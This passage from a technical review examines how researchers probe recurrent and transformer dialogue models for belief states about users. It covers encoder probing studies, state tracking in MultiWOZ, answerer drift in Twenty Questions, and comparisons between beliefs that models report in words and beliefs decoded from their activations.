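The next question may stay the same even if the edit has an effect, so it makes sense to measure the Q-values too. Let $D$ be the Q-value of game B's question minus that of game A's. The share of the difference that the edit transfers is

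$$\frac{D_{\text{edited}} - D_A}{D_B - D_A}$$

For example, if $D$ is −0.4 in game A, 0.6 in game B and 0.1 after the edit, the edit has moved $D$ halfway from its value in game A to its value in game B, and the agent now prefers game B's question. An edit of the same size in a random direction should move $D$ much less towards game B's value, and so should an edit to the answer to an unrelated question. The experimenter should also check that the edited state is no further from states in real games than those states usually are from one another.

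To test whether the agent holds a belief rather than a stored answer, the experimenter can reuse the pairs of games that differ only in "yes" and "Yes I think so". Changing the agent's memory from the firm answer to the doubtful one should make the agent more inclined to ask "Is this person male?" again, because repeating the question lets it correct the form. If the agent stores only the likelier answer, its memory will not differ between the paired games, so there will be nothing to transfer.

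### When the agent misreads a reply

The agent's mistakes provide a test that requires no editing. Suppose a user means no but says "Yes I think so", and the agent writes "yes". The experimenter finds the nearest hidden states in other games and looks up what those users meant. If the hidden state is a belief state, those users should have meant yes, because the agent has access to what a user means only through the replies.

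The network should act on the information only as strongly as the evidence supports. With the invented frequencies used earlier, an ideal player who hears "Yes I think so" would be 78% sure that the user meant yes. The table shows what to expect from different kinds of memory.

| What determines the nearest neighbours | Share of neighbours that meant yes |
|---|---|
| The exact belief | 78% |
| The agent's own entry, "yes" | about 98% |
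| Traces of the same game, if the search includes it | close to 0% |

The 98% is the precision of Hybrid-RL's "yes" entries. The last row refers to the earlier problem of neighbours from the same game, which would make the network appear to track the truth here. Retrieval error is also misleading, because it rises when a network follows the mistake, even though the correct belief would follow it too.

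The test should leave out the agent's cautious "unknown" entries. Wrong "yes" and "no" entries are rare, so the experimenter would need many games to collect enough of them, but the simulator can supply those games.

Giulianelli and colleagues found a similar pattern in their LSTM. In sentences where the network later chose the wrong verb form, probes for the subject's number fell below 50% accuracy after a misleading noun. The network's memory tended to indicate the wrong number, because the probes would have been at chance if the number had simply been lost.

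Later evidence can show whether the network tracks a belief or only records the agent's entries. If the user then answers "yes" to "Is this person female?", an ideal player would revise the earlier answer to "no", while the form would still contain "male: yes". If the network tracks a belief, the nearest neighbours should now mostly come from games in which the user meant "no" to the first question. The revision should also affect the agent's next action. Writing "yes" for "female" would leave nobody in the database who fits and lose the game, so an agent that acts on the revised belief should write "unknown" and ask again whether the person is male.

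## How later dialogue models have been tested

Zhao and Eskenazi's agent chose its questions from a fixed list. Most later dialogue models generate their own replies, and researchers have usually probed them for facts about the conversation rather than a probability distribution over what the user might mean.

### Recurrent and transformer encoders

In *Probing Neural Dialog Models for Conversational Understanding*, Saleh, Deutsch and colleagues (2020) tested three kinds of model, each with an *encoder* that processes the conversation so far and a *decoder* that writes the next reply. They trained all three on everyday conversations from a website for learners of English. The first was a recurrent network whose decoder starts from the encoder's final state. The second was a recurrent network with *attention*, which also gives the decoder access to the encoder's vectors for every earlier word.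 The third was a transformer. The small models had about 14 million parameters, and the large ones had about 70 million and were first trained on Wikipedia.

They then ran text from eight other tasks through the encoders and trained a small neural network to predict each task's labels from the resulting vectors. The tasks included identifying the topic of a conversation, spotting contradictions and working out what a customer wants to do. For comparison, they trained the same kind of network on averages of the model's *word embeddings*, the vectors it assigns to words regardless of context.

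| Model | Small: encoder state | Small: word embeddings | Large: encoder state | Large: word embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent | 64.4% | 70.5% | 73.6% | 73.8% |
| Recurrent with attention | 67.8% | 69.7% | 74.0% | 74.0% |
| Transformer | 60.7% | 74.7% | 65.0% | 74.3% |

These are average accuracies over the eight tasks. (For the small recurrent network, Saleh and colleagues print averages of 60.2% and 65.7%, which do not match its eight scores, so the table gives recalculated ones.)

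The recurrent encoders did better than the transformers at both sizes, but no encoder beat its own word embeddings on average. GloVe, a set of ready-made word vectors with no dialogue training, scored about 74%. A probe can evidently do most of these tasks by detecting which words occur, so a high score is weak evidence that a model tracks the conversation.

The customer's intention is a more useful target because it often takes several turns to establish. The large recurrent encoders scored about three points higher than their word embeddings on this task, while the large transformer scored 13 points lower than its own. But training on conversations with the utterances in random order lowered the average score by at most two points, so the encoders had apparently learned little from the order of the turns.

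In *Do Encoder Representations of Generative Dialogue Models Encode Sufficient Information*, Parthasarathi, Pineau and Chandar (2021) tested untrained encoders, which Saleh and colleagues did not do. Parthasarathi and colleagues trained four recurrent encoders and a transformer on MultiWOZ, a collection of conversations about booking hotels, trains and restaurants, and saved a copy of each after every pass through the data. They then fitted logistic regressions to each encoder as it was before training, at its best BLEU score and at the end of training.

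The table compares the plain LSTM with the transformer. The scores are F1, which combines precision and recall, multiplied by 100.

| Target of the probe | LSTM, untrained | LSTM, best BLEU | Transformer, untrained | Transformer, best BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current topic | 35.9 | 88.6 | 80.3 | 31.7 |
| Slots the user has just filled | 39.7 | 66.9 | 45.6 | 29.6 |
| All slots filled so far | 29.5 | 52.6 | 62.9 | 22.8 |
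| All values given so far | 13.3 | 18.8 | 39.6 | 5.6 |
| Type of database query needed next | 29.0 | 57.2 | 38.5 | 7.8 |

Training raised the LSTM's score on all 16 MultiWOZ tasks and lowered the transformer's on 14 of them. Yet the transformer wrote replies much closer to the human ones, with a BLEU score of 29.4 against the LSTM's 15.8. Another recurrent encoder, which processed sentences and conversations in separate layers, had scores that varied widely between runs and were often lower after training than before.

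Parthasarathi and colleagues conclude that recurrent networks may preserve task information better than transformers. The untrained transformer's result casts doubt on this conclusion, because it scored 62.9 for all slots filled so far, higher than any trained recurrent encoder. This is probably because the experimenters averaged the transformer's vectors over all the words. An average of nearly random word vectors still records roughly which words occurred, and a word like "cheap" is enough to identify its slot.

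The transformer's decoder receives each word's vector separately, so training does not favour an informative average of those vectors. The plain LSTM's decoder depends on the encoder's final state, which is also the state that was probed. This difference may explain part of the contrast, but not all of it, because the LSTM with attention improved almost as much as the one without.

### A conversation the model can reread

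The language models behind present dialogue systems are mostly transformers. In each layer, attention adds information from earlier tokens to the vector at the current token $t$:

$$z_t = \sum_{i \le t} \alpha_{t,i}\, v_i$$

Here $v_i$ is information from token $i$, and the weights $\alpha_{t,i}$ add up to 1. The weights depend on the content of the tokens, so the model can put most of the weight on one reply from much earlier.

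The 2016 agent carries information from earlier replies only in the 256 numbers of its hidden state and the 256 of its memory cell. Qwen-3-1.7B, the small language model that Dai and colleagues studied, produces a separate vector for every token at every layer and keeps the earlier vectors when a new token arrives. A 500-token conversation produces about 29 million numbers.

The original reason for expecting a belief state is weaker for transformers. A recurrent network permanently loses whatever it leaves out of its memory, so training rewards a good summary of the dialogue. A transformer has access to the complete dialogue, which is also a sufficient statistic, and can work out what it needs each time it replies.

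Dokme and Heck (2026), in *Lost with a Map*, examined where eight language models hold the state of a conversation. The models had to write database queries for users in MultiWOZ and a similar collection called SGD. Dokme and Heck used linear probes to look for information in two places: the words in which the user stated a value, such as the name of a hotel, and the *decision point*, the last token before the model writes its query.

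| Target of the probe in MultiWOZ | Place | Score across the eight models |
|---|---|---|
| Active domains, such as hotels or trains | decision point | F1 of 0.93 to 0.98 |
| Slots the user has constrained | decision point | F1 of 0.75 to 0.81 |
| Exact value | the user's own words | 96% to 99% correct |
| Exact value | decision point, three turns later | 18% to 31% correct |
| Exact value | after the experimenters supply the slot's name | 62% to 94% correct |

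The models seem to look up a value when they are about to write it. A probe could not read most of the values at the decision point, but they became readable as soon as the slot's name appeared. Probing only at the decision point would make it seem that the models had forgotten them.

Dokme and Heck confirmed this by blocking attention from later tokens to the user's original words. The models then chose the correct value 20–24% of the time, down from 47–61%. Blocking other passages of the same length changed accuracy by less than one percentage point. The models therefore relied heavily on the original words, although some information may also have reached the query through later tokens.

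Successful decoding means something different in a transformer than in a recurrent network. If a probe recovers an answer from the 2016 agent's hidden state five questions later, the answer must have survived ten updates of the network's memory. In a transformer, a probe at the user's words succeeds almost automatically, because the model has just processed those words. A probe at the decision point may succeed because attention copied the answer from earlier in the dialogue one layer before. In both cases the model has access to the answer, but the probe does not show that the model carried it forward.

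To test for that, an experimenter could block only the decision point's access to the original reply and leave the tokens in between unchanged. Anything a probe still recovered about the reply would have to come through those later tokens. The pairs of games that differ only in whether the reply is "yes" or "Yes I think so" would suit this test well if the later text was identical.

Keeping the whole record also causes problems when users change their minds. In SGD conversations where this happened, probes identified the old value where it was first mentioned 87% to 90% of the time, and the new value where it was mentioned 89% to 94% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. In a separate set of constructed conversations, a probe at the decision point identified the current value only 51% to 59% of the time.

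The models often did better than this probe. On the cases the probe got wrong, a Mistral model with 24 billion parameters and the two models with about 70 billion still chose the current value 76% to 82% of the time. The information was evidently available to them in a form the probe missed. Nonlinear probes on four of the eight models did no better than linear ones.

The outdated value also continued to affect behaviour. Dokme and Heck collected queries in which a model had used an outdated value, then hid the mention of that value and ran the model again. This corrected 17 of 28 errors (61%) by a Qwen model and 47 of 121 (39%) by a Llama model, while hiding other passages corrected 7% to 11%. A tracker that had replaced the old value in its belief state would not need the outdated mention hidden to answer correctly.

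### Predicting the next move in spoken dialogue

Avsian, Dokme and colleagues (2026), in *LATENT-IM*, tried to recover dialogue state from the activations of speech models, which are language models that accept audio. Their target was a person's next move (acknowledge, check, explain, ask or reply), rather than a list of slots or a belief about the user. The conversations came from three collections in which one person instructs another, for example in drawing a route on a map.

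They averaged the model's internal vectors over each turn and trained a small recurrent network on the resulting sequence, leaving the speech model unchanged.

| Method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Always predict the most common move | 0.42 |
| Ask GPT-4o, with a few examples | 0.42 |
| Use only the true previous move | 0.54 |
| Simple probe on the transcript's word embeddings | 0.57 |
| Recurrent probe on the transcript's word embeddings | 0.56 |
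| Simple probe on the internal vectors | 0.58 |
| Recurrent probe on the internal vectors | 0.60 |

Avsian and colleagues argue that the speech model has already computed the state and that their network only reads it out. The evidence is thin, since the internal vectors improve on word embeddings by only one to four points. On one collection, the recurrent probe scored 0.58 and the simple probe 0.50, but that improvement came from the recurrent probe's own memory, so it is not evidence of memory in the speech model.

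The accuracy is modest partly because people respond to the same remark in different ways, so even the best predictor would often be wrong. Where people mostly agreed on the next move, the recurrent probe scored 0.61 against an estimated ceiling of 0.68, and elsewhere it scored 0.46 against 0.49. Across types of preceding remark, its uncertainty had a correlation of 0.95 with the variety in people's responses. The probe therefore gives a graded distribution of the kind a belief state needs, but the distribution covers what a person will do next, not what they meant.

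The experimenters could also change the speech model's behaviour by adding a direction to its internal vectors. Adding the direction for asking a question raised the share of questions from 5% to 96%. But they calculated these directions separately from the recurrent probe, using the change in the vectors at the start of a reply. The result therefore shows that the directions can control what the model does, but not whether the model normally uses the information that the probe found.

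### A secret with no written record

In *Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) reversed the roles in Twenty Questions by making the language model the answerer. They gave it a list of ten numbers or ten named things and told it to choose one without revealing which. Another model then asked yes/no questions. After each answer, the researchers copied the conversation, asked the model in the copy which item it had chosen, and continued the original game without that exchange.

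The table shows how often the named item changed from one turn to the next, and how many games contained contradictory answers.

| Model | Changes, numbers | Changes, things | Contradictory games, numbers | Contradictory games, things |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 43% | 23% | 0% | 0% |
| Seed-1.6 | 17% | 11% | 43% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 38% | 38% | 81% | 41% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 100% | 12% | 0% | 3% |

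All four models changed their choice at least once in 95% or more of their games. The models date from 2024 and 2025, so the rates may not hold for current ones.

Luo and colleagues describe the changes as drift in an internal belief, but they did not examine activations. Their "belief" is the set of probabilities that the model assigns to the digits 0 to 9 when it answers the side question. A simpler explanation is that the model never chose an item. The conversation contains no record of a choice. A model could answer the side question by naming any item that fits its answers so far, and it would then have to name a different item whenever a new answer ruled out the previous one.

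GPT-4o's record fits this explanation, as it often changed items but never contradicted itself. An answerer can avoid contradictions by rereading its own replies. Armstrong (2026), in *Written Once, Read Differently*, found that a model's earlier replies influence its later ones. In 22 open-weight models, changing the model's earlier answer about a subject from "no" to "yes" altered its answer to a different question about the same subject. Removing a single direction from the models' internal vectors reduced this effect to at most 17% of its original size.

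Luo and colleagues also trained a Qwen model to keep its probabilities in the side branch close to their starting values. The rate at which the model changed its reported secret fell from 37% to 14%, but its answers still contained a contradiction in every game.

### Beliefs reported in words and beliefs decoded from activations

A questioner's beliefs are easier to check, because the experimenter knows the secret. Choudhury, Williamson and colleagues (2025), in *BED-LLM*, obtain them by sampling. They ask a language model for candidates that fit the conversation, then use the same model to check each candidate against every earlier answer. They discard those that fail and give the rest equal weight. The system also proposes several questions and asks the one with the highest *expected information gain*:

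$$\mathrm{EIG}(x) = H\left[p(y \mid x)\right] - \mathbb{E}_{\theta}\left[H\left[p(y \mid \theta, x)\right]\right]$$

$H$ is entropy, a measure of uncertainty, $x$ is the question, $y$ is the answer and $\theta$ is the secret. The formula takes the uncertainty about the answer and subtracts the uncertainty that would remain if the secret were known. In an example with invented numbers, "European?" scores $0.97 - 0.17 = 0.80$. Asking whether the person prefers thrash metal to death metal scores $0.89 - 0.88 = 0.01$, because the answer would be hard to predict for almost any person who could be the secret.

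With this method, GPT-4o identified 93 of 100 animals, compared with 25 without the check against earlier answers. The model could therefore detect that many of its own suggestions contradicted the conversation, so a sample of its suggestions understates what it can infer. The filtered belief is still crude because, like the query hypothesis of the 2016 agent, it either includes a candidate or excludes it, so a hedged reply cannot make a candidate slightly less likely.

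Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, asked for graded beliefs and checked whether they followed Bayes' rule. They had a model rate how well each candidate animal fitted the whole game and scaled the ratings to add up to 1. They also obtained the model's probability for each separate answer $y_i$ to question $x_i$, and multiplied these together:

$$p(\theta) \propto \prod_i p_{\text{model}}(y_i \mid \theta, x_i)$$

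For example, a model might give the answer "yes, it swims" a probability of 0.98 for an otter and 0.7 for a dog, and the answer "no, it isn't a common pet" a probability of 0.95 for an otter and 0.05 for a dog. If these were the only candidates and equally likely at the start, the otter should have a probability of about 0.96 after both answers. A model that rated the two animals as equally good fits for the whole game would be inconsistent with its own estimates.

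All five models that Filbry and colleagues tested without reasoning departed far from this rule within a few questions. With reasoning, the best of them, Gemma-4-31B, stayed mostly consistent for up to 10 questions. The test measures only consistency, so a model that was wrongly certain that otters cannot swim could still pass.

They also asked three models for probabilities of related future events, such as a film scoring above two different thresholds. When they asked about each event in a separate chat, the answers broke the probability rule being tested in more than half the scenarios, for nearly every combination of model and rule. When they asked within a single chat, this happened in 10% of scenarios for Gemini-2.5-Pro and in one of 30 for Gemma. In a single chat, the models could reread their earlier estimates, so the agreement may have come from the text and not from a stable belief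 inside the model.

When someone asks a model to state a belief in words, the model can first reread the conversation and reason at length, so its report may contain a conclusion that was not in its internal vectors when the question arrived. The report may also leave out information that the vectors contained. A decoded belief comes from vectors recorded at a particular moment, before any such question, but decoding it requires labelled examples and a probe that may do some of the inference itself.

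Sobotka and colleagues tested three game-playing language models by using probes to predict hidden information and by asking the models for the same information in words. The probes were more accurate than the models' answers in four of the five comparisons, including one on an opponent's card in poker.

The exception was The Chameleon, a party game in which one player has to work out a secret word from the others' clues. For that word, the experimenters measured how closely the internal vectors matched the vectors of the possible words, instead of training a probe. The reversal may therefore be due to a weaker decoding method.

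The other comparisons favour the probes somewhat, because the probes learned from the true answers in many games. A fairer test would use the same games to fit a simple correction to the models' reported probabilities, for instance lowering them if the models were usually overconfident. If the probes still did better, the internal vectors would contain information missing from the reported probabilities.

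A model with access to the whole record can still weigh it incorrectly. In the repeated games, the decoded beliefs overweighted the first and most recent rounds, and the belief updates moved further from Bayes' rule as play went on.
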